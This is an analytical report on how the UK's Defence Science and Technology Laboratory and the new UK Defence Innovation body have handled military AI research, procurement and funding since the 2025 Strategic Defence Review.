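# Dstl's AI programme after the 2025 Strategic Defence Review and the creation of UK Defence Innovation

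## What the 2025 review said about Dstl and military AI

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the in-house science and technology organisation of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). The government created Dstl on 1 July 2001, when it broke up and partly privatised its predecessor, the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. Dstl has around 4,800 staff, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, at Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire, according to *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, Dstl's short history for its 25th anniversary in 2026. Some of its laboratory science has almost no commercial market, such as the work that identified the nerve agent Novichok within days of the 2018 Salisbury attack. Dstl also advises the MOD on what to buy and pays companies and universities to do research for the MOD.

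AI has been one of Dstl's specialisms for some years. In May 2018, when Dstl was running more than £20 million of AI-related research, the MOD launched an AI Lab at Porton Down. According to Dstl's *AI and data science*, the lab linked the AI work in Dstl's various programmes, advised the MOD on the opportunities and threats of machine learning, and built ties with universities and suppliers. In September 2023, Dstl led a five-day beach landing off the Hampshire coast to collect data, with about 130 people, 13 vessels, several drones and more than 50 cameras and sensors (Chuter, 2023, *Britain unveils details on AI defense programs*). Some participants landed in formation and others left their boats in deliberate chaos, so that the visual, infrared, sonar and radar recordings would cover many kinds of movement. The MOD meant to use the recordings to train software to recognise objects such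 as other vessels.

The Strategic Defence Review, published on 2 June 2025, proposed a narrower Dstl and armed forces that use far more AI. The politician Lord Robertson, the retired general Sir Richard Barrons and the foreign policy expert Fiona Hill, all from outside the MOD, led the review. In his foreword to the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), Defence Secretary John Healey accepted all 62 of their recommendations.

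Dstl's chief executive, Paul Hollinshead, wrote in its annual report (2025) that Dstl's expertise had shaped around 80% of the papers underpinning the review. This is Dstl's own estimate, and Hollinshead did not explain what counts as shaping a paper. Shaping a large share of the papers also does not imply much control over the review's conclusions. The reviewers collected written responses from the MOD and then had more than 150 experts on 27 panels test them. One result was a proposal to concentrate Dstl's own research on a few subjects.

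### Why the reviewers wanted to split research from buying

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review based its plans for technology on an "innovation cycle" with three stages: "find it", "buy it" and "use it". It said the MOD should find technology by paying for early research and looking out for inventions made elsewhere. Buying means getting a good idea to the front line quickly, on terms that give companies a reason to invest. Using technology well requires trained people, an organisation that can adapt, and a common digital system to which all software-enabled equipment connects. The review judged the MOD far too slow, noting that it takes an average of 6.5 years to award a contract for projects worth more than £20 million.

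Dstl belongs mostly to the "find it" stage, and the reviewers wanted to divide that stage between two organisations. They reasoned that paying for science, from basic principles to laboratory tests, requires different skills, partners and ways of working from shaping a commercial market through contracts. Someone who has spent a career working with university chemists, for example, may not be suited to negotiating a three-month deal with a drone startup. The reviewers also believed that much of the best innovation now comes from private companies, often in "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications.

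This argument is plausible, but it rests on general principles, and the chapter on innovation gives no example of Dstl doing harm by mixing the two jobs. Separation also has a drawback, because a promising laboratory result must now pass from one organisation to another before anyone can buy it. To address this, the review proposed placing both organisations in the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the MOD that develops, buys and supports equipment. Military headquarters would give the group's director a set of problems to solve each year, and the director would report every quarter on how much research was being put to use.

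Part of this arrangement predates the review. The government announced UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), the body for finding and buying commercial technology, in March 2025, and Dstl joined the National Armaments Director Group that April. The reviewers mainly added a plan for the research side.

### The two organisations in Box 7

The plan is in Box 7 of the review, which lists each organisation's duties. Early-stage research would go to a new Defence Research and Evaluation organisation, formed from Dstl and the MOD's Defence Science and Technology teams. Those teams work at head office for the Chief Scientific Adviser. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology* page, they agree how to divide money across the core research programme and oversee a network of scientific advisers.

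The merger would therefore put a customer and its supplier under one roof. In March 2025 the framework document of Dstl (2025) still gave the Chief Scientific Adviser the job of commissioning the research portfolio. Under Box 7 the new organisation would both design and deliver the early-stage part of it, following the priorities of the National Armaments Director, while the Chief Scientific Adviser kept a role in policy guidance and outside contacts. The organisation would also:

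- explain the MOD's problems to universities, and form long-term "anchor partnerships" with a few trusted ones;
- watch for early scientific advances and place contracts to prove that an idea works;
- take part in classified research with allies;
- drop projects that are not delivering.

UKDI would deal with products. Its staff would look for existing commercial solutions, including partial or "good enough" ones, and would describe a problem to companies instead of giving them a specification. They would introduce inventors to the MOD's procurement teams and sometimes act as a startup's first customer. UKDI would also coordinate the armed forces' innovation hubs and the competitions of the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds outside inventors and firms and which Dstl had been hosting. It would have a ringfenced budget of at least £400 million a year, which the MOD could not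 spend on other purposes.

The Strategic Defence Review addresses Dstl's name only in two footnotes. One describes the new research body as "potentially retaining the Dstl brand", and the other allows the MOD to keep the brand "for this more focused organisation". Keeping the name is therefore no evidence that the MOD ignored the recommendation, and whether the MOD followed it has to be judged by what the laboratory does.

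### AI and the in-house list

The reviewers used "more focused" to mean that the new organisation's internal research should concentrate on a few national security issues in which the country needs its own skills and control. They wanted the "central, dominant effort" to go to four things: chemical and biological defence, which they called essential and urgent; novel weapons, including explosive materials; counter-terrorism technology, including specialist munitions; and the upkeep of unique test facilities such as Porton Down.

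AI is not on the reviewers' list, which is a marked change from the priorities Dstl had set for itself. Dstl's *The Science Inside 2021* (2021) named five research areas for greater emphasis: AI, autonomy, cyber, novel weapons and space. Only novel weapons made the reviewers' list. The list also leaves out robotics and human-led autonomous systems, which Dstl counts among its top research and funding priorities on its web page about autonomy.

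AI is prominent elsewhere in the review. The review called a shift towards autonomy and AI an "immediate priority" for the conventional forces, on the grounds that it had brought greater accuracy and cheaper weapons in Ukraine. It also called for a digital targeting web, a network that links sensors and decision-makers to effectors (whatever acts on a target, such as a missile, a drone or a cyber operation), with AI helping to process the data. Box 7, though, mentions AI only once, when it assigns UKDI the "Scan" activities of the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which are essentially a search for AI products and uses worth trying.

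Perhaps the reviewers wanted AI work to move to industry and universities. Unlike nerve agent defence, AI has a large commercial market, and it is the first example they gave of a field in which the MOD should measure its success by the number and scale of UK suppliers. Their treatment of research money is consistent with this. In the chapter on the armed forces they asked for protected investment in AI "research and development", but the recommendation at the end of that passage is for a fund to speed up the adoption of AI and does not mention research.

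Grace Cassy, one of six people who worked alongside the three lead reviewers, gave an account that fits this interpretation. In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), she wrote that UKDI's core function should be to get contracts, and so revenue, to a wider range of companies, including the younger technology firms that had been so important in Ukraine. She did not mention Dstl or in-house research, but her article is short and mostly about procurement, so the omission is only weak evidence.

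It is also possible that Dstl keeps AI by commissioning outside research and advising the MOD, while doing less of it in its own laboratories. The wording allows this because the four priorities limit only internal research. The reviewers also wanted closer collaboration with the United States on AI and autonomy. Under Box 7, the new research organisation would be the natural British participant in any classified research this involves.

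Commissioning would not be new to Dstl either. In June 2022, Defence Online (2022) reported, it gave the Northern Irish company Kainos a £7 million contract for AI experiments, with the AI firm Faculty as a partner. A month later it announced a research centre with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. Say (2022) reported in *Dstl announces Defence Centre for AI Research* that the centre would study problems such as how to train machines without vast amounts of data. ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* also lists AI wargaming, the management of multiple sensors, and ethics. Across all subjects, research by outside partners made up 34.9% of Dstl's costs in 2024–25, down from 42.4% a year earlier because of limits on external spending. The outside research on which this interpretation depends was therefore a shrinking share of Dstl's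 costs when the reviewers wrote.

A central question is how much AI research an organisation must do itself to be a good buyer and adviser. Dstl holds that some work has to stay in government, because it is sensitive or because allies need a government partner, and that Dstl needs its own expert staff to do it. The 2023 beach landing is a fair example. BAE Systems, Thales and other companies took part, but it is hard to imagine a university assembling thirteen vessels and two armed services to produce training data. To keep government scientists current, the reviewers proposed that expert researchers hold affiliated posts at partner universities from the 2026–27 academic year.

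Neither list in Box 7 includes responsibility for testing the AI that the forces buy, which is a further and arguably more serious gap. In 2021 Dstl had described assessing and evaluating equipment as one of its main outputs, and the proposed organisation has "Evaluation" in its name, yet the only duty on its list that involves testing is maintaining special facilities.

The reviewers may have left AI off the laboratory's list because they saw it as a responsibility shared across the MOD, so the omission should not be given too much weight. AI has never had a single home in the ministry. The MOD's 2022 AI strategy stated that AI had "no single overall owner" and made the Defence AI Centre, a separate unit, the focal point for AI research and development. The 2025 review likewise called for a lead for data and AI in each procurement portfolio, and for common technical standards from the MOD's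 Chief Information Officer.

On balance, the review is more consistent with Dstl commissioning and advising on AI than with Dstl giving it up, since it does not include an instruction to stop. But it doesn't protect Dstl's AI research either. If budgets were tight, a manager who followed Box 7 would have good grounds for cutting AI before chemical defence.

### The deadlines

Three of the review's recommendations contain the dates that matter most for Dstl and military AI. The government accepted all three, but that does not show whether the MOD met the dates.

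| Recommendation | What the reviewers asked for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The Defence Research and Evaluation organisation and UKDI | December 2025 |
| 29 | A Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre, at initial operating capability | February 2026 |
| 5 | A first version ("minimum viable product") of the digital targeting web | 2026 |
| 5 | Delivery of the digital targeting web | 2027 |
| 29 | A protected Defence AI Investment Fund | None |

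The 2026 entry is uncertain. Recommendation 5 mentions both the targeting web and a secure cloud for secret data, on which the web would depend, in the same sentence, so the "minimum viable product" could be a first version of either. The recommendation gives no sum for the AI fund and does not name a body within the MOD to run it.

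## How UK Defence Innovation was formed and what Dstl does now

The MOD set up UKDI on 1 July 2025, as recommendation 7 proposed, five months before the reviewers' deadline. The recommendation also included turning Dstl into a Defence Research and Evaluation organisation, but there is no public sign that this has happened.

In March 2025 the MOD created the National Armaments Director Group under an interim director, Andy Start, and Dstl joined it a month later. In *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament that September, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) explained that Dstl's chief executive now reports to the National Armaments Director. The move did not by itself change Dstl's legal form as an executive agency, which belongs to the MOD but has its own management and accounts. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl): Framework Document* (2025),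 Dstl recovers its operating costs by charging its customers in the MOD and the rest of government. Pollard also said that the MOD was reviewing Dstl's status, but in 2026 the government's register still classed Dstl as an executive agency.

### How DASA became part of UKDI

DASA was about nine years old when the MOD merged it into UKDI. It worked mainly through competitions, in which a government customer described a problem, companies and universities sent in proposals, and DASA funded the development of the best ideas. DASA also offered Defence Innovation Loans to small firms. According to an April 2026 answer by Pollard, *Defence* (2026), the government had made four of these loans since July 2024, worth £3.33 million in all. All four came from rounds in financial years before UKDI's launch.

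UKDI took in three other groups of staff along with DASA. According to *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025), by the technology trade association techUK, these were the Defence Innovation Unit from the MOD's head office, Future Capability Innovation from Defence Equipment & Support (the MOD's main buying agency), and the armed forces' own innovation hubs, including jHub.

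UKDI took over all of DASA's work. UKDI's *A new era for Defence Innovation* said that companies' current competitions, services and partnerships would "continue as normal" during a twelve-month transition. The position of staff was less clear, because the Ministry of Defence's launch announcement left UKDI's workforce structure to be worked out over the same twelve months. The ministry also promised regional teams to look for useful inventions among small firms and university spin-outs.

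Dstl had hosted DASA, and some of that connection outlasted the merger. In July 2026 applicants to a space technology competition, announced in UK Defence Innovation's *UKDI launches Space to Innovate Delta Drop*, still had to send non-technical questions to an "accelerator" mailbox at Dstl. This suggests that UKDI and Dstl had not fully separated their administration a year after UKDI's launch, though the address is weak evidence of who employs the people answering it.

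UKDI has a new responsibility for what happens after a competition. According to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025), it would use different kinds of contract to take companies from a prototype to manufacturing at scale. In November 2026, however, the work UKDI was advertising looked more like DASA's old business, with competitions for toxic gas detectors, battlefield power supplies and defences against drones, among other things. None of the headline competitions was specifically about AI, although a counter-drone system, for instance, may well use it.

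### Whether UKDI became fully operational

UK Defence Innovation launched in July 2025 at "Initial Operating Capacity", according to WiredGov's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025), and ministers promised it would be fully operational by July 2026. On 21 May 2026, in an answer about funding for software and AI firms, Pollard (2026), in *Defence*, still described full operation as being in the future.

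There seems to have been no announcement that UKDI met the target. The Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), which went to Parliament on 15 July 2026, lists the launch of UKDI among the year's achievements but does not describe it there as fully operational. The accounts cover the year to March, so they would not necessarily do so, although the same list includes a later event, the opening of a drone testing centre in June. UKDI is plainly running competitions, but it is unclear whether it has all the staff and powers that the MOD had in mind. "Fully operational" is also hard to check because the launch documents set no measurable test for it.

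The MOD was more willing to declare success for the wider Group. On 13 April 2026, its *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires* announced that the Group was complete and had replaced eight procurement budgets with one. In *Andy Start departs MoD after completing procurement restructure*, published the same day, Markson (2026) listed Dstl as a separate component of the Group and DASA as part of UKDI, under the heading "Options and Commissioning".

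By June this had changed, and the Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group* page listed Dstl and UKDI side by side in a unit called National Armaments Innovation. This fits the reviewers' plan for separate organisations within one Group, and sharing a unit may make it easier for Dstl to hand over promising results to UKDI.

### What happened to the Defence Research and Evaluation organisation

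Ministers never rejected the proposal. Three weeks after the review came out, Maria Eagle, then the minister responsible for procurement, told Parliament that the new organisation would be "an evolution of Dstl and Defence Science and Technology" and that design work remained (Eagle, 2025, in *Defence*). On 24 July she gave the same answer to a separate question about when it would be fully operational, and did not give a date (Eagle, 2025, in *Defence*). In September Pollard said the MOD had not decided on a delivery model and would settle it as part of the design of the National Armaments Director Group.

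The MOD has since declared that Group complete, and no Defence Research and Evaluation organisation appears in it. The July 2026 annual report lists the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory by its full name. In September 2026, *Dstl launches new strategic communications wargame* (Fessey, 2026) reported that Dstl, still under that name, was supplying the game to the MOD and 15 NATO countries.

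Since the MOD was free to keep the name, a better test is whether Dstl has merged with the Defence Science and Technology teams. The Group's page names only Dstl and UKDI as parts of National Armaments Innovation. It introduces them with "including", so the teams could be there too, but it would be odd not to mention the merger if it had gone ahead. Most likely, the MOD missed the December 2025 deadline and then let the new organisation's separate identity lapse, while keeping the option of reshaping Dstl gradually.

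According to Eagle's answers, ministers wanted a "more focused" Dstl to do three jobs. It would do early-stage research that officials must lead, and maintain essential skills that the market cannot sustain, such as chemical and biological defence. It would also make the MOD an "intelligent customer", meaning a buyer with enough expertise to judge what companies offer. AI is hardly a skill that the market cannot sustain, but it could fit either of the other two jobs. The intelligent customer role is probably the stronger reason to keep AI specialists at Dstl, because the MOD intends to buy so much AI.

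### Dstl's AI research since the review

Most of the AI work that Dstl has made public since the review is research it pays others to do. Dstl and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main public funder of university research in those fields, jointly support doctoral students, AI and quantum research hubs and a computing programme (Groves, *Dstl and EPSRC partnership funds AI and doctoral research for defence*, February 2026).

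Through the partnership, the research council brought together around 60 academics, government scientists and people from defence for a week-long event, known as a "sandpit", to think about how AI could help with national security decisions. Two funded projects came out of it. Richard Walters of the Alan Turing Institute leads one, AiTASHA, with partners at Warwick, Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Cardiff universities. AiTASHA has £1.25 million in funding over two years.

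AiTASHA is meant to help intelligence analysts, who often have far more data than they can read, much of it unreliable. The researchers want to build a system that recommends which data an analyst should look at first and what further information would be most useful to collect. They want it to be explainable, so that an analyst can see the grounds for a recommendation and defend a decision based on it. The project also includes work on ethics and on how people use such tools.

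This is the sort of work that Box 7 left open to the research organisation. The project's two-year budget is small, at less than a fifth of the £7 million that Dstl committed to AI experiments by Kainos in 2022. We can't judge from a single project how much AI research Dstl does in its own laboratories, and some of that research will be secret.

Dstl has also looked for other partners. In October 2025 Pollard told Parliament that Dstl officials had begun "initial conversations" with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, about technology beyond the next generation (Pollard, 2025, *Defence*). Dstl's chief executive, Paul Hollinshead, also spoke for a large data-gathering exercise with American and Australian companies (Government Transformation, *UK conducts its largest ever AI trial for the Defence Sector*). Eagle was still procurement minister at the time,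 so the exercise took place no later than the summer of 2025 and may predate the review.

The MOD has started to look outside Dstl for help with testing AI, a duty that Box 7 did not assign to anyone. In June 2026 the ministry's leaders wrote to all staff about AI. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), commits the ministry to working with the AI Security Institute, a civilian government body that tests advanced models, on ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". It mentions neither Dstl nor UKDI. The National Armaments Director co-signed the letter, so the omission does not mean that his organisations have no part in the plans. Still, it is surprising that the letter gives Dstl no role in evaluating AI, given its past work on evaluating equipment.

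### Who does what in a joint competition

In 2026 UKDI and Dstl launched a £2.8 million competition for electro-optic sensors, which turn visible or infrared light into electronic signals. These sensors produce much of the imagery that military AI interprets, but the competition is for sensing technology, not AI itself.

The space competition of July 2026 shows how UKDI handles the early steps. UKDI published a document describing the problem and held a webinar on 8 July to explain it. The next day companies could book 15-minute private sessions to put technical questions to the competition team. They then submitted proposals. In a joint competition, Dstl would naturally help define the problem and judge whether proposals would work, while UKDI would run the process and deal with the companies. If Dstl's usual charging rules apply, UKDI would pay for this help as a customer.

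UKDI was still promoting the launch of the sensor competition in November 2026 and had not publicised any winners. Nobody outside the MOD can therefore tell which organisation will supervise the winning companies' work, or who will decide whether the armed forces buy the result. The reviewers' division of labour will matter most at those later stages.

### Access to Ukraine's battlefield data

On 24 August 2026, in Kyiv, Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a partnership that makes Britain the first foreign country with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. It may be the year's most important AI agreement for British defence researchers, although neither UK Defence Innovation nor Dstl has a stated part in it. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026), thousands of daylight and infrared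 cameras across the battlefield feed the Avengers database. They have recorded millions of objects, including tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed attack drones, and developers can use the recordings to train AI models.

Britain offers its universities, researchers and technology companies in return. Three British startups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are taking part in pilot projects. One pilot uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects intruders, and the government was about to install it at a defence site. Another will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots. When the government described who would do this work, it named companies and referred generally to academics and military experts, but didn't mention Dstl or UKDI. Either could still be involved, since the MOD was one of the departments that issued the announcement.

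The agreement weakens one argument for doing AI work in government, which is that only a government laboratory can provide realistic training data. Dstl had to stage a beach landing in 2023 to get such data, but companies may now be able to use recordings of an actual war on a far larger scale. The argument still has some force because the government's examples are all of land and air targets, and a navy that wants to recognise small boats off a beach will still need someone to film them.

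### Is UKDI a single hub?

Before UKDI existed, MPs had complained about the number of bodies involved in military AI. At one hearing, according to a UK Parliament transcript, the chair listed the Defence AI Centre, jHub, Defence Digital, Dstl and several others, and spoke of a "say-do gap" between the MOD's rhetoric and reality. Ministers presented UKDI as the solution, a single focal point for innovation.

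Pia Hüsch and Linus Terhorst of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, were not sure that UKDI would be a real hub. In RUSI's *Same, Same but Different?* (2025), published soon after the launch, they wrote that an "umbrella" over existing units could mean many things. They thought UKDI's authority over DASA was clear but its relationship with the other units was not. They took the size of the ringfenced budget as a sign of a real hub, provided that the money was new. They mistakenly placed UKDI within Strategic Command; the ministerial statement had put it in the National Armaments Director Group.

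Hüsch and Terhorst also thought a single hub could have drawbacks. Separate hubs duplicate work, but they can try different ideas with different suppliers, while a central body might commit everyone to the same wrong choice. But a large central body has a better chance of changing procurement rules that reward officials for avoiding risk. Their model was the US Defense Innovation Unit, which takes about 120 days on average to award a prototype agreement.

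Later evidence about UKDI's formal structure mostly resolves their doubt in its favour. DASA and the other units now belong to one organisation, which reports directly to the National Armaments Director. For AI, however, the MOD created a separate Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce in June 2026 to get AI into use across the armed forces. It placed the taskforce under the Chief of the Defence Staff, outside the Group that contains UKDI and Dstl. The taskforce can bypass the usual procurement and recruitment processes, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page lists UKDI and Dstl only as "related organisations", along with the AI Security Institute and a Defence AI and Autonomy Centre.

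The taskforce has its own "Industry Front Door" through which companies can submit ideas, a service much like the one UKDI was supposed to provide. The front door is not a way to win a contract, though. The MOD says any contracts will go through the appropriate commercial channels, and UKDI could be one of them.

Recent purchases suggest that it often won't be. In November 2026 the Royal Navy itself awarded the British company Arondite a multi-million-pound contract for AI software to help the UK Commando Force make battlefield decisions (Chapman, 2026, *Arondite to equip UK Commando Force with Cobalt AI software*). On 2 December Arondite won another £3.1 million to let the MOD swap AI models from different suppliers in and out of the same software. Sovereign AI, a government programme to support British AI companies, awarded that contract as part of the taskforce's work (Cabinet Office,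 2026, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*). The government didn't credit either award to UKDI.

UKDI did merge the older innovation units, but it is not the single hub for military AI. Hüsch and Terhorst's argument implies that this need not be a failure, because several buyers can back several approaches. However, a small AI company faces a choice between UKDI, the taskforce, Sovereign AI and the individual services, which is fairly close to the confusion that MPs complained about before UKDI existed.

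## What the funding announcements amount to

The government has announced billions of pounds for new military technology since the spring of 2025. *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s main spending plan, sets aside only about £300 million specifically for AI, none of it explicitly for Dstl. The plan covers £298 billion of spending from 2026–27 to 2029–30 and gives rougher figures for the five years after that. The MOD calls these figures "indicative" and may defer, change or cancel any of the programmes.

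The main announcements overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice.

| Announced | Sum | Period | Recipient and purpose | New money? | Stated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | £400m a year | From 2025–26 | UKDI, for novel and dual-use technology | Unclear, probably part relabelled | None |
| May 2025 | More than £1bn | Not given | Targeting web | Unclear | None |
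| December 2025 | £142m | UKDI's first year | Drones and counter-drone technology | Probably part of the £400m | None |
| June 2026 | £1.6bn | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | UKDI | No, the same £400m a year | None |
| June 2026 | £1.8bn | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Targeting web | Unclear, probably includes the earlier £1bn | None |
| June 2026 | £5.5bn | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Digital backbone (shared networks and cloud services) | Unclear, for an existing programme | None |
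| June 2026 | At least £17bn | 2030–35 | Targeting web and backbone | Not yet funded | None |
| June 2026 | £100m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce | Mostly new | All |
| June 2026 | £100m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Project FRONTIER, for decision-support software, and related work | Mostly new, for an existing programme | All |
| June 2026 | £100m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Army command software (£80m) and underwater surveillance (£20m) | Unclear | All |
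| June 2026 | £2.1bn | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Core science and technology research | Unclear | None |
| June 2026 | £580m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Dstl's buildings and facilities | Unclear | None |

The £300 million understates the total, because the MOD also expects to pay for AI inside larger programmes such as new fighter aircraft. A broader estimate comes from its plans to spend at least 10% of the equipment budget on novel technology, which include "AI and autonomy" spending that rises from £380 million in 2026–27 to £1.3 billion in 2029–30, or about £3.6 billion over the four years. However, the MOD does not separate AI from autonomy, and it counts "uncrewed systems" separately, with spending on them expected to fall over the same period. Some of the growth may therefore come from how officials classify projects.

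### Why the Plan was late

In October 2025 Pollard told Parliament that the Plan would come out that autumn, but it did not appear until 30 June 2026. The main cause of the delay seems to have been a shortage of money for programmes the MOD had already promised. In Hansard's *Defence Investment Plan*, an opposition MP demanded that the government find the £28 billion that the Chief of the Defence Staff had reportedly said was needed. The MP added that if it would neither find that sum nor provide the money before 2030, the minister answering should have resigned along with his colleagues.

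John Healey was defence secretary when the government launched the AI taskforce in June 2026, but he had left the post by 15 June. Dan Jarvis had replaced him by the time the Plan came out, and Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by 24 August.

The Plan gave the MOD £15 billion more over four years than the government had agreed in 2025. Other departments gave up 1% of their capital budgets to help pay for it, according to the defence secretary's statement. The MOD also moved £1 billion between its own programmes.

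In April 2026, the parliamentary research briefing *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence* (WiredGov, 2026) reported concerns that the delay was hindering parliamentary scrutiny and long-term planning by industry.

### The targeting web as an example

The targeting web shows how hard it is to tell what an announcement is worth. In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* promised more than £1 billion for the web, without specifying the period or the share for AI. Thirteen months later the Plan gave it £1.8 billion over four years. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, called this an "additional" £1.8 billion, but the ministry did not use that word.

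The £1.8 billion probably includes most of the first billion. In December 2025 Pollard (2025), in *Military Intelligence*, said that since 16 June the MOD had signed no contracts for the web's capabilities or equipment and only short-term ones for help with planning. The MOD is therefore unlikely to have spent much of the first billion before the Plan's four years began. Some of the £1.8 billion may not be new money for the MOD. In an earlier answer, Pollard (2025), in *Military Intelligence*, described the web as a way to reuse existing equipment and programmes as well as add new ones.

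Rozouvan listed two items within the web's funding up to 2029–30, £420 million for the digital backbone and £740 million for connecting sensors, decision-makers and effectors. Together they come to £1.16 billion, £640 million short of £1.8 billion. The Plan explains most of this gap, because it presents the two items as a selection of what the MOD considers its "most transformative investments", not as the whole budget.

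The £420 million and the £740 million also belong to different budgets. *Military Intelligence* (2026), the Ministry of Defence's July 2026 answer to an MP's question about the backbone, includes the £420 million in the backbone's £5.5 billion. That money pays for four measures, which the MOD would not describe in detail, to protect the backbone against cyber attacks and other threats. Only the £740 million is for the web itself, so the Plan does not itemise about £1.06 billion of the £1.8 billion.

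Even the £740 million is only partly for AI. It covers targeting, the analysis of imagery and maps, a cloud service for secret data, and more resilient navigation and timing signals. AI could help a great deal with imagery, but the forces would need reliable navigation signals whether or not they used AI.

There is also a smaller discrepancy. The Plan's figures for the web and the backbone add up to £7.3 billion, but its summary gives £7.5 billion for the two together. Rounding could account for most of the difference, but not all. The gap matches the £200 million for the AI taskforce and Project FRONTIER, which the summary does not list separately. The £7.5 billion may include that money, but the MOD does not say so.

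The £17 billion for 2030–35 also covers the web and the backbone, and works out at £3.4 billion a year, compared with about £1.9 billion before 2030. techUK calls the backbone a "long-running" programme, and it already featured in the MOD's 2021 digital strategy, so much of this money would maintain and replace ordinary military IT. The later period also includes work to bring the web to full operating capability, years after the reviewers' 2027 delivery date. The government has yet to allocate the money, and will decide defence budgets for those years at future spending reviews.

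### How much of UKDI's budget is new

In March 2025, the MP James Cartlidge asked the MOD a series of questions about UKDI, several of them about its budget. The MOD repeatedly sent the same long reply, which is reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Cartlidge*. In it, the MOD promised a ringfenced budget for a body that would "consolidate, cohere and simplify" existing structures, but did not say whether the £400 million was new.

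Some of UKDI's funding is almost certainly not new, because UKDI took over work that the MOD was already funding. DASA had funded 1,715 projects, according to Pollard, by the time UKDI retired the DASA name on 2 February 2026. The MOD's announcements do not give the final-year spending of DASA and the other merged units, which is needed to work out how much UKDI has gained.

UKDI's budget is not growing either. At UKDI's launch, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) announcement *Launch of new body to harness innovative tech* promised "at least" £400 million a year. The Plan's £1.6 billion over four years only meets that minimum, so inflation will reduce its value while the MOD's total budget rises from £68.3 billion to £79.1 billion.

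Ministers have not set an AI share. In an answer about UK Defence Innovation's finances in November 2025, Pollard said only that the year's budget would focus on novel technologies, including dual-use systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid £140 million boost for drone and counter-drone tech* gives a better idea of what UKDI buys. Its named examples add up to about £70 million, roughly half the total:

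- more than £25 million for Excalibur, an uncrewed submarine for the Royal Navy;
- £20 million for laser weapons;
- £12 million for an uncrewed aircraft that would be launched in the air and work alongside others;
- £7.5 million for an uncrewed helicopter;
- £5 million for prototypes of autonomous systems for the Army, such as drones to support its Apache helicopters.

The MOD described only Excalibur as an AI system, although the helicopter and the Army's drones would need software to operate on their own. Some of UKDI's spending is on existing work, such as the helicopter, whose trials were already under way as part of a £60 million programme.

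### Whether the AI Investment Fund exists

The MOD has created the Defence AI Investment Fund that the review recommended, but it is small and not really a separate fund. The Plan's summary puts "AI investment fund" in brackets after the taskforce's name. The taskforce has a ringfenced budget of £100 million over four years, or £25 million a year, to spend on military planning, drone swarms, intelligence analysis and understanding radio signals where an enemy is jamming them. Part of the other £100 million, which is for Project FRONTIER and related work, will go on computing power, which the MOD considers a serious constraint on its use of AI.

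In July 2026 an MP asked how much capital the fund had invested. Pollard replied in August that £7.2 million of the "£200 million AI investment fund and associated initiatives" was "existing committed activity". This most naturally means that the other £192.8 million is for new work, but it might mean that the MOD had committed only £7.2 million so far.

The fund is £100 million or £200 million, depending on whether it includes Project FRONTIER. The taskforce's budget is protected, as the reviewers asked, but it is a sixteenth of UKDI's over the same period, and neither UKDI nor Dstl controls it.

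### UKDI's budget compared with Dstl's

Dstl handles much more money than UKDI. Dstl's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* (2024) put the value of its work that year at more than £1 billion, with £526 million done by Dstl itself and £562 million through industry and universities. Dstl charges its customers for its work, so this total is a reasonable guide to its income. UKDI's £400 million is a little over a third of that total.

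UKDI's entire budget is also smaller than what Dstl spent on outside research in 2023–24. UK Defence Journal put that spending at £461.1 million, with 4.8%, or about £22 million, going to universities. The reviewers wanted UKDI to lead on dealing with companies, but Dstl was already a bigger customer for many of them. Dstl's outside spending has since come under pressure, and fell as a share of its costs in 2024–25.

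Total MOD spending on research and development was £3.1 billion in 2024–25, about 5% of the ministry's budget, according to WiredGov. UKDI's budget equals about 13% of that, but it is not simply a slice of it, because UKDI may also pay for manufacturing and for finished products. The other categories overlap too:

- Dstl's research for the MOD is part of the £3.1 billion, but its work for the Home Office and other departments may not be.
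- Dstl was still hosting DASA in 2024–25, so some of the money in its accounts may now be in UKDI's budget.
- If UKDI pays Dstl for technical advice, the same pounds will be in UKDI's budget and Dstl's income.

The Plan does not suggest that the MOD is moving research money from Dstl to UKDI. It gives core science and technology £2.1 billion over four years, more than UKDI's £1.6 billion, though it does not state Dstl's share. The only new Dstl building it names is a laboratory at Porton Down for research on biological threats, one of the subjects the reviewers wanted Dstl to concentrate on. But AI comes first in the Plan's list of research priorities for Dstl and UKDI after 2030. This is the clearest sign in the budget papers that the MOD still expects Dstl to work on AI, although the Plan does not attach a sum to this priority.

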